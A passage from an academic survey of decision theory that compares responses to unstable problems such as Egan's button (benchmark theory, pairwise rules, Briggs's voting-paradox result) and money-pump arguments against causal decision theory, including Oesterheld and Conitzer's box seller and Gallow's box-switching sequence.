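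Gallow's rule also gives the verdict Ahmed wanted in Dicing with Death. Someone who goes straight to a city will expect that tossing the coin would have been better by 49, while someone who tosses it will expect that going straight to a city would have been better by only 1.

Gallow has another complaint about CDT, which doesn't depend on the button case. A fairy godmother has left a cake, worth 10 to the agent, in the city where she predicted the agent would go. If the agent goes to Damascus, the godmother is 90% likely to have predicted it, and if the agent goes to Aleppo, the godmother is 60% likely to have predicted that. CDT recommends Aleppo if the agent starts out more than 80% confident that she will go there, and Damascus if she starts out less than 80% confident. Suppose there are five equally good roads to Aleppo and one to Damascus, and the agent initially thinks she is equally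 likely to take any of the six. CDT then recommends Aleppo, but with only one road to each city it would recommend Damascus. Gallow's rule recommends Damascus however many roads there are, because the expected improvement is 8 for Damascus and 2 for Aleppo.

David Barnett had independently reached the same rule for two acts, which he calls graded ratifiability. Both of Paul's options fail Jeffrey's test, but refraining fails it by 5 and pressing by 85, so refraining is the more ratifiable of the two. Barnett applies this comparison to every pair of acts, whatever else is available, and his rule sometimes leads to cyclic preferences. Gallow's example has three boxes and a predictor who is right 80% of the time:

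- If she expected P, she left $50 in R.
- If she expected Q, she left $150 in P.
- If she expected R, she left $100 in Q.

The reason to prefer P to Q has strength 115, the reason to prefer Q to R has strength 80, and the reason to prefer R to P has strength 15. On Barnett's view, the agent prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

Gallow thinks that cyclic preferences are irrational, so he adds a procedure for breaking cycles, adapted from a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman devised. The agent lists her reasons from strongest to weakest and works down the list, striking out any that would complete a cycle with those above it. Here she strikes out the last and chooses P. If ties allow more than one order, she may choose any act that ranks first under at least one of them. In Schwarz's second twin case, where benchmark theory recommends pressing neither button, this procedure recommends pressing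 the red one.

Podgorski treats a choice as a tournament, comparing each act with every other and using the overall results to determine the winner. The margins in each comparison are the same as Barnett's. With three boxes like Gallow's, each box wins one comparison and loses one, so counting wins alone would produce a tie.

Podgorski's reason for comparing acts in this way also applies in ethics. He thinks CDT gets into trouble because its evaluation of the options depends on which one the agent chooses, and many ethical views have this feature. For example, someone deciding which of two children to adopt may want to do what is best for her child, but whichever she adopts will be her child. Podgorski thinks we shouldn't privilege the point of view that comes with either choice. He thinks we should ask how much better or worse each option is than the other, judged from the point of view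 the agent would have if she chose it.

### When the button offers more

Under benchmark theory and all the pairwise rules, Paul should refrain because he has more to lose by pressing than to gain. Schwarz tests this by changing the value of a world without psychopaths from 10 to 100. By Gallow's measure, pressing now scores −80.5 and refraining scores −90.5. Benchmark theory halves both figures, so Paul should press under all these rules. With these credences, the verdict changes once a world without psychopaths is worth more than 90.

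Schwarz does not find pressing clearly wrong in the original case. But he says that if he imagines finding it clearly wrong because it would almost certainly kill him, it makes no difference to that judgment whether the prize is worth 10 or 100. Egan allowed an exception for a small chance of a sufficiently good outcome, but a 5% chance of 100 adds only 5 to the value of pressing, while a 95% chance of dying subtracts 85.5.

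The rules also don't reliably give Egan's verdict on Mary, who gains 10 if she hits Alfred and loses 10 if she misses. Suppose she is 90% sure she will miss if she shoots, and 95% sure she would have hit him if she refrains. Shooting scores −8 and refraining −9, so under the rules she should shoot. If we swap the two percentages, she should refrain. Anyone who thinks shooting is irrational presumably thinks so because Mary would probably miss, which is true in both versions.

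This seems a worse problem than the strange three-option cases, because it arises with only two options and concerns the judgement the rules were meant to capture. A defender can say that when the prize is large, refraining is a serious mistake by Paul's own standards, since he will probably have passed up 100. But he will also be alive, and if it is irrational to press a button one expects to be fatal, his survival should count for more than the missed prize.

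### Options that nobody takes

If Paul's only options are to press Ahmed's blue button, which carries a penalty of 1 and is no sign of psychopathy, or to press nothing, both benchmark theory and Gallow's rule recommend pressing it. In the next case, he can also press the original button.

- Benchmark theory excludes the blue button, because the original does the same thing for free and so dominates it. The two remaining options are the original button and nothing, and Paul should do nothing.
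- On Gallow's rule, Paul has a reason of strength 80 to prefer nothing to the original button, one of strength 8 to prefer the blue button to nothing, and one of strength 2 to prefer the original to the blue. He strikes out the last and presses the blue button.

Under benchmark theory, adding a button that Paul won't press stops him from pressing a different one. Gallow's rule avoids this, but it has Paul choose a dominated act. Gallow accepts that this can happen. In a case he takes from Spencer and Wells, a predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes she expected the agent not to point to. She is always right about people who point with their left hand and no better than chance about people who point with their right. Pointing with the right hand costs a tiny fee, so whichever box holds the money, pointing to a box with the left hand gets slightly more than pointing to the same box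 with the right. Gallow still recommends the right hand, because someone who points with the left can be sure that the $100 is in the other box.

Wedgwood proves that any theory that agrees with his about pairs of options must sometimes change how it ranks existing options when new ones are added. His example has two states and three boxes.

| | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Credence in state 1 if chosen |
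|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 | 10% |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 | 10% |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 | 90% |

Given only two of the boxes, the agent should prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. So if all three are available, any ranking without a cycle has to reverse at least one of these preferences. The rules reverse different ones. Benchmark theory picks A if the average includes all three boxes, and B if the average excludes A, which C dominates. Gallow's rule picks C.

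Wedgwood sees nothing wrong with such reversals. An agent who can take only A or B is in a different situation from one who can also take C, and a theory only has to rank the options consistently within each situation. Schwarz agrees that there is no general objection to reversals, but he objects that benchmark theory reverses rankings in cases where the extra option clearly shouldn't matter. For example, suppose Paul is offered a third act, worth −210 if he is a psychopath and −10 if he isn't, and choosing it would give him no evidence about whether he is one. With the simple average, pressing scores 10 and refraining 5, so under benchmark theory, adding a terrible option that he won't take makes it rational for him to press.

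Excluding dominated options removes this example. But Schwarz reports Rachael Briggs's reply that we can add a state of negligible probability in which the terrible act is best. The act is then no longer dominated, but it still shouldn't affect whether Paul presses.

Podgorski thinks some reversals are worse than others. He finds it easier to accept that an extra option could make a forbidden act permissible than that it could make one obligatory. He also thinks a reversal is worse if the extra option is dominated.

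### Why every rule has a counterexample

Briggs explains why these problems keep coming back. *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010) begins by observing that EDT seems to go wrong in cases like the smoking lesion and CDT in Egan's cases. Briggs then compares choosing an act to holding an election in which the acts are both the candidates and the voters. Act A votes for B over C if B looks better than C on the supposition that the agent has chosen A. Two conditions on the result look attractive:

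1. **Unanimity:** if A looks better than B whichever act the agent supposes she has chosen, the rule should rank A above B.
2. **Self-determination:** how the rule ranks A and B should depend only on how they compare on the supposition that she has chosen A and on the supposition that she has chosen B.

No rule can meet both conditions in every problem and always produce a ranking without cycles. Three acts are enough to prove it. Suppose the votes are as follows:

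| If the agent has chosen | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A | B |
| B | A | B | C |
| C | B | C | A |

The votes of A and B both put A above B. By the second condition, C's vote on this pair doesn't matter, so the rule must rank the pair as it would if C's vote agreed. By the first condition, that means putting A above B. By the same argument, the rule must put B above C, because the votes of B and C both do. It must also put C above A, because the votes of A and C both do, and so its ranking is a cycle.

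CDT meets the first condition but not the second. The credence it uses for each state depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each available act, so adding roads to Aleppo can change its recommendation. EDT meets the second condition but not the first, since it recommends one-boxing when both votes favor two-boxing. Barnett's rule meets both, but its preferences are cyclic. Gallow's rule avoids cycles but violates both conditions. It has Paul press the blue button even though the original looks better by 1 whatever he supposes he has chosen.

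Wedgwood answered an early version of Briggs's argument by rejecting unanimity. He thinks that, as in a discussion, all that matters is the strength of each option's own case, not how many votes it gets. But a two-boxer should be reluctant to give up unanimity, because it is the condition that rules out one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A defender of one-boxing could also say that her act's own case is the strongest.

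If a counterexample is any problem in which a rule breaks one of these conditions, Briggs's result means that every rule that avoids cycles has counterexamples. Some rules may still be better than others, since someone may care much more about one condition than the other, or may mind violations only in problems that people could face. But a bad verdict in an unstable problem is not enough to justify replacing CDT, because the replacement will have bad verdicts too, and we have to compare them with CDT's.

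### The new rules and the six tests

None of these rules mentions buttons or psychopaths, and all of them deal with the problem as posed, without changing Paul's desires or requiring earlier commitments from him. The rules differ mainly in whether they have an independent justification and how much adjustment they have needed.

Jeffrey's requirement is the least suspect of being ad hoc, since he proposed it more than twenty years before Egan described the button. The lexical rule's second step has much less justification. A two-boxer has already rejected EDT as a guide to action, and her only apparent reason for using it to break ties is that she needs some way to choose and EDT gives the wanted result in the button case.

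Wedgwood designed benchmark theory to accommodate Egan's cases, but its two main ideas would be worth considering without them. One is that we should evaluate each act using the credences we will have if we do it, and the other is that we should ignore how good a state is if we can't affect it. Neither idea determines where to put the benchmark. Podgorski is mistaken in saying that its position makes no difference when there are two options. If we measured each act against the worst one in its state, pressing and refraining would both score 0 in a case where pressing is certain proof of psychopathy and refraining is certain proof of the opposite. Wedgwood chose the midpoint partly to avoid verdicts like this. He excluded dominated options after Briggs and Brian Hedden pointed out that he needed to, and he leaves open which version is best for many options. This looks like retuning, although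 he gives a reason for each change.

Gallow's distinction between two kinds of news is as general as Wedgwood's idea about states, and it explains his verdicts on pairs of options without needing a benchmark. His way of breaking cycles also rests on a sensible principle, that stronger reasons should override weaker ones. His rules for ties are harder to justify. He admits that he must restrict them because otherwise adding a duplicate of an existing option could change the verdict, as a voting example with seven candidates shows.

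Podgorski has the broadest independent reason for his theory, since he would want a solution to choices like the adoption case even if nobody had thought of Newcomb's problem. But he also mentions a variant that permits either act when both are ratifiable, for readers who agree with Bassett about the bank payment case. He says the rest of his theory fits either version. The general reason therefore doesn't settle what to do in that case, and a reader could choose the version that gives the verdict she already wanted.

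All the pairwise rules, and benchmark theory with dominated options excluded, keep CDT's correct verdicts that an agent should smoke in the lesion case and refuse to pay in XOR blackmail. They also keep CDT's other disputed verdicts, so an agent who follows any of them confesses when her twin is in the other cell and pays the researcher once the virus is out.

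## Testing the theory over a sequence of choices

The arguments over Paul's button and Death's cities rely on judgements that an act is irrational, which some people don't share. An argument about money might depend less on shared judgements. If a theory leads its followers to hand over money that they could have kept by walking away, something seems wrong with the theory.

Newcomb's problem doesn't show that CDT leads to a sure loss, because the two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than she brought. Critics of CDT have therefore looked for a Dutch book, a set of deals that an agent will accept one by one and that together guarantee her a loss. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) points out that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility, and that CDT is a version of that rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer think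 it would be odd to accept Dutch book arguments for maximizing expected utility but reject them when they count against CDT.

The possibility of a Dutch book also affects how often CDT's followers will get into trouble. A two-boxer can ignore Newcomb's problem if she never expects to face it, but a stranger who can make money from people who follow CDT has a reason to look for them.

### Two boxes for sale

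Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. The buyer and seller both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. EDT recommends refusing, which costs nothing.

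A buyer who follows CDT uses the credences he has before taking account of his own choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted he would buy B1 and B2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. These add up to 1. A box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so

- Cr(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂
- Cr(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

The two credences add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. The corresponding box is worth at least $1.50 to him, which is at least $0.50 more than its price, so he prefers buying it to refusing, whatever he believes about the prediction.

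Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. She expects to make $0.25 on the sale even if she follows CDT herself, because she is predicting somebody else's choice.

The seller can be right less than 75% of the time and still profit. Suppose she guesses which box he will buy with 55% accuracy and puts in $2.10 instead of $3. He still thinks one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, but the box he buys is worth 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

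### Paying to avoid the offer

A causal decision theorist could object that the $0.25 is an average conditional on buying, and that the dispute is about whether such averages should guide choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore turn the average loss into a certain one. They could have let the buyer return his box for a small fee, since he regrets buying it, but a buyer who foresaw this might not buy in the first place. They add an earlier choice instead:

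1. On Sunday, the seller makes her prediction and fills the boxes.
2. On Monday, she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she will not offer him the boxes.
3. On Tuesday, if he hasn't paid, she offers him the boxes as before.

The buyer follows CDT, knows that he will still follow it on Tuesday, and can't commit in advance to doing otherwise. On Monday, he therefore treats Tuesday's purchase as outside his control. He predicts that he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. Paying $0.20 is better, so he pays. This guarantees a loss of $0.20, when he could have lost nothing by refusing on both days.

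If there is a mistake here, the buyer would make it on Tuesday. Someone who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. In another version, the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision about their joint account, and it seems sensible for her to pay to keep her husband away from the boxes. The sequence makes the loss certain, but anyone who thinks buying a box is rational has no reason to blame the husband either.

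### Paying to switch boxes

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a sequence that is harder for causal decision theorists to explain. An agent tells an assistant which of three boxes to take for her. A predictor has filled the boxes based on which one she expected the agent to end up with.

| Predicted final box | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
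| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

The predictor is right 80% of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10% of the time. After the agent chooses a box, the assistant offers to let her switch to the next box for $60: A to B, B to C, or C to A. The third box is no longer available.

Suppose the agent chose A, and let a be her credence that she will keep it. According to CDT, keeping A is worth 70a − 70. B is worth 70a, so paying $60 to switch to it is worth 70a − 60. Switching is better by $10 for any value of a, and the same is true if she began with B or C, so she pays $60 whatever she chose. Since the box she ends up with is worth $0 on average, she loses an average of $60. She could have had the same box for free by choosing it at the start and declining to switch.

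This argument needs only a weak principle, which Gallow calls Minimal CDT. If an agent has two options, and one looks better than the other whichever she supposes she will choose, she should take it. Gallow accepts this principle, as do the defenders of deliberation and the others who propose benchmark and pairwise rules. His argument therefore applies even to causal theorists who would never buy a box from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller.

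Gallow explains why the agent's preference between A and B can change when C disappears. With all three boxes available, B beats A, but C beats B and A beats C, which gives her an indirect reason to favor A. Removing C removes that reason. He admits that this doesn't get her $60 back.

### Ahmed's bets

Ahmed uses a sequence of bets to attack the idea behind two-boxing, that one shouldn't choose an act if one knows that a particular alternative would be better. Schwarz describes Ahmed's case, Newcomb Insurance, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if and only if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

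| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The predictor is almost always right, so an agent who follows CDT will bet "right" at the second stage. Knowing this, she may take one box or two at the first stage, depending on what she thinks the prediction was. Either way, she carries out a dominated sequence. One-boxing and betting "right" is worse in both columns than two-boxing and betting "wrong", and two-boxing and betting "right" is worse in both columns than one-boxing and betting "wrong". Ahmed concludes that causal theorists have no motivation left for avoiding dominated acts.

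But the agent doesn't lose money by one-boxing and betting "right". She gets $125 almost every time. The objection therefore depends on whether avoiding dominated acts commits her to avoiding dominated sequences.

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed also describes a single bet that an agent who follows CDT is certain to lose. Suppose the world is deterministic, and let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

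| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

CDT recommends Bet 1 because she can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* concludes that a case of this kind refutes CDT.

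This bet involves no predictor, so the same problem would arise for any agent in a deterministic world who bets on the causes of her own acts. But a two-boxer can treat the past as a perfect Newcomb predictor. If she takes Bet 1 and loses $1, she can say that Bet 2 would have lost $10. The bet is unlikely to persuade her unless she already doubts the same kind of reply in Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed also argues that followers of CDT can't rationally bet on deterministic laws of nature. If the past and the laws determine that an agent will keep her hand down, she can suppose that she raises it with the past unchanged only by supposing that the laws are different. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes two solutions that keep CDT's rule. One lets the agent suppose impossible situations, and the other describes her bets in terms that refer to the same laws in every situation she considers.

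### Whether CDT accepts these deals

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying from the seller, because the buyer should first deliberate to equilibrium. If he decides on B1, he has evidence that the money is in B2. If he decides to buy neither, he has evidence that both boxes are full. No decision is stable, so he should remain undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee which one he will end up with, he finds $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average. He then does better than a follower of EDT, who gains nothing, and he has no reason to pay on Monday.

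Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate a similar defence based on tossing a coin. The seller may be able to predict that the buyer will toss a coin even if she can't predict how it will land. She can then leave both boxes empty whenever she expects a toss, and again none of his options is stable. Or she can watch him and remove the money if he takes out a coin. Tossing it would now cause the boxes to be empty, so CDT recommends that he choose without it, and he buys a box as before.

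The defence also fails if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. Schwarz accepts that there is then no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He isn't drawn to the idea that buying a box is right, but he could understand the view that no option is either permissible or forbidden. Someone who expected to buy a box anyway would then do well to pay the $0.20. He isn't sure how bad this would be. On this view CDT no longer recommends the loss, but it gives no useful advice to a program whose code the seller has read.

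Deliberation helps less with Gallow's boxes, because paying to switch is a stable choice. The agent could avoid this only if the predictor couldn't foresee which of three equally good boxes she would pick. In that case, Schwarz says, she should keep the box she has.

### Whether the losses count against it

Gallow defends the agent who pays to switch by comparing her to a community that overuses its common land. Each of her temporal selves chooses rationally, but none can control what the others do, and their choices together leave her worse off. Schwarz makes a similar point about Newcomb Insurance. At each stage the agent controls only her present act, so it doesn't matter that a different combination of acts would have been better.

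However, as Schwarz himself points out in objecting to Gallow, communities overuse land because their members want different things, whereas the agent wants the same total payoff at both stages. He thinks her situation is closer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect and two agents both begin with A. The one who follows CDT will switch to B, so the predictor has put −$100 in A and nothing in B. Even after paying to switch, she is $40 better off than if she had kept A. The one who follows EDT will keep A, so A is empty and B holds $100. He gives up $40 by not switching.

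Schwarz explains why she does worse than the follower of EDT. This doesn't remove the other complaint, that with her boxes exactly as they were, she could have chosen B at the start and kept her $60. Her only answer to that is that she had no control over her later choice.

In the seller's offer, the appeal to different selves explains Monday's payment but not Tuesday's purchase. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice changes because the predictor has examined the agent in the meantime. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's view of the purchase changes only because the purchase has become his present choice.

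A defender of CDT might say instead that the buyer is unlucky to have met this seller, since one can design a trap for any theory. But a trap that fines everyone who uses a theory gives them no way to keep their money, whereas anyone offered these boxes can refuse both and lose nothing, whatever theory he follows. The seller also doesn't need to know more than the buyer. In one variant, somebody else makes the prediction and fills the boxes, and the seller never looks inside.

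The reply that other theories lose money too is stronger. Wells's light-and-coin case is a sequence in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT, and Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) gives another. Weatherson adds that for almost any two theories, there are cases where each does better on average than the other. Gallow notes that anyone who rejects EDT because of Wells's sequence should also reject Minimal CDT because of Gallow's.

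Strangers can also make money from people who follow EDT. The sender of the letters in XOR blackmail does this, and so has a reason to seek out more of them. The seller's offer therefore shows at most that following CDT can lose people money, not that EDT avoids this problem.

### Choosing a whole plan

In the version with the $0.20 payment, the buyer treats his present act as something to choose and his later act as something to predict. Gerard Rothfus proposed a plan-based version of CDT that removes this difference. The agent compares whole plans by their expected effects, so she evaluates future acts the same way as present ones. Rothfus designed the theory for a similar sequence, in which CDT leads an agent to prefer a smaller sum to a choice that guarantees a larger one.

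On Monday, the buyer can plan to pay $0.20, buy B1, buy B2, or buy nothing. Sunday's prediction is already fixed, so by the same arithmetic as before, at least one plan to buy a box is worth $0.50 or more. He therefore refuses to pay the $0.20 and no longer makes a sure loss. But on Tuesday he buys a box and loses $0.25 on average, five cents more than he would have paid on Monday. The original offer involves only one choice, so plan-based CDT recommends the same choice there as ordinary CDT.

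It does better with Gallow's boxes, where any plan to switch is $60 worse than a plan to start with the box she would switch to. But this works only if the agent sticks to her plan at the second stage. If she compares only the plans still open to her then, she will pay to switch.

One could have the buyer follow the plan he would have committed to before Sunday, when his commitment could still affect the prediction, and he would then buy nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a theory of this kind, on which the agent follows the plan that CDT would have had her commit to before the first choice in the sequence. On this theory, a trivial early choice can change what the agent should do later. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's boxes. She should take one box, because the sequence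 began before the scan. If she had not had the peppermint decision to make, the sequence would have begun after the scan and she should take both.

Treating future acts like present ones can also cost an agent money. Schwarz describes a choice between two doors. The left door leads to a transparent box containing $7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever one she thinks the agent would take after going in. Suppose the agent has no idea which box holds the $10. Planning to go right and take the black box then has an expected value of $5, and so does planning to take the white one, so the best plan is to go left for $7. But if the psychologist is reliable, an agent who goes right will find the $10 in whichever box she picks, so she does better if she predicts her later choice instead of planning it.

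Control over both choices can also be a disadvantage. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds to Newcomb Insurance the option of tossing a coin to decide how many boxes to take. An agent who chooses a whole plan in advance can settle only on tossing the coin and betting "wrong", which gets her $75 on average. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an agent who makes the two choices separately takes one box, bets "right" and gets $125.

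Plan-based CDT has an independent motivation, since it seems arbitrary to evaluate an act differently just because it comes later. But applying that reasoning gives a poor result with the two doors and doesn't help with the seller's offer. Rothfus himself shows that, in some sequences, the kind of failure he was trying to fix still occurs when present and future acts are evaluated alike.

### How far the defect extends

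If refusing to buy is the only rational response to the seller, CDT as usually stated sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. The offer also shows that the causal assumption can produce a doubtful verdict that dominance doesn't support. Neither box dominates refusing, because the buyer loses $1 if he buys an empty one. A two-boxer can therefore reject CDT's verdict here and still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

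Oesterheld and Conitzer mention one way to do this. The buyer could use several sets of credences, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Buying either box is then worth −$0.25, and refusing is worth $0. Two-boxing is still better than one-boxing, since it yields $1,000 more on every set. Under this pessimistic rule, Paul would also not press Egan's button when the prize is 100, although he would under benchmark theory and the pairwise rules. But the rule needs a general way to decide which sets of credences to include.

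Benchmark theory and the pairwise rules do badly here. Suppose the seller's mistakes are split evenly between the other two predictions. If the buyer decides to refuse, each box is 87.5% likely to contain the $3, so refusing looks $1.625 worse than buying. If he decides to buy, buying looks only $0.25 worse than refusing. Under the pairwise rules, which compare these shortfalls, he should buy. He should also buy under the simple version of benchmark theory, which scores buying at about −0.71 and refusing at −1.08. Under lexical ratificationism he should refuse, because none of his options is ratifiable and EDT ranks refusing first.

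| Rule | Seller's offer | $0.20 to avoid it | $60 to switch boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with the agent's starting credences | Buys | Pays | Pays |
| CDT after deliberation, tie-break unpredictable | Undecided, gains $0.50 on average | Declines | Declines |
| CDT after deliberation, tie-break predictable | No stable choice | Pays if he expects to buy | Pays |
| Benchmark theory and pairwise rules | Buys | Pays | Pays |
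| Lexical ratificationism | Refuses | Declines | Pays |
| Pessimistic CDT | Refuses | Declines | Pays |
| Plan-based CDT | Buys | Declines | Declines if she keeps to her first plan |
| EDT and FDT | Refuses | Declines | Declines |

The pessimistic agent considers only the boxes she can still end up with. Keeping her box is worth −$70 at worst and paying to switch is worth −$60 at worst, so she pays. Among the rules that recommend two-boxing, the only ones that keep her from paying the $60 are those that let her hide her choice from the predictor and those that hold her to an earlier plan.

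*Dutch-Booking CDT* makes the much broader claim that one can exploit a CDT agent whenever her causal expectations differ from the conditional expectations that EDT uses. That would cover ordinary Newcomb problems too. But the post is a short note that doesn't try to be rigorous about which problems the argument works for, and a later version has superseded it.

How much money CDT's followers would lose in practice depends on how predictable they are. A person may be hard to predict, and she can also randomize her choice by tossing a coin in her pocket. But if the seller has the code of a deterministic program, the seller can predict its choice and could make the same offer to every copy of it.
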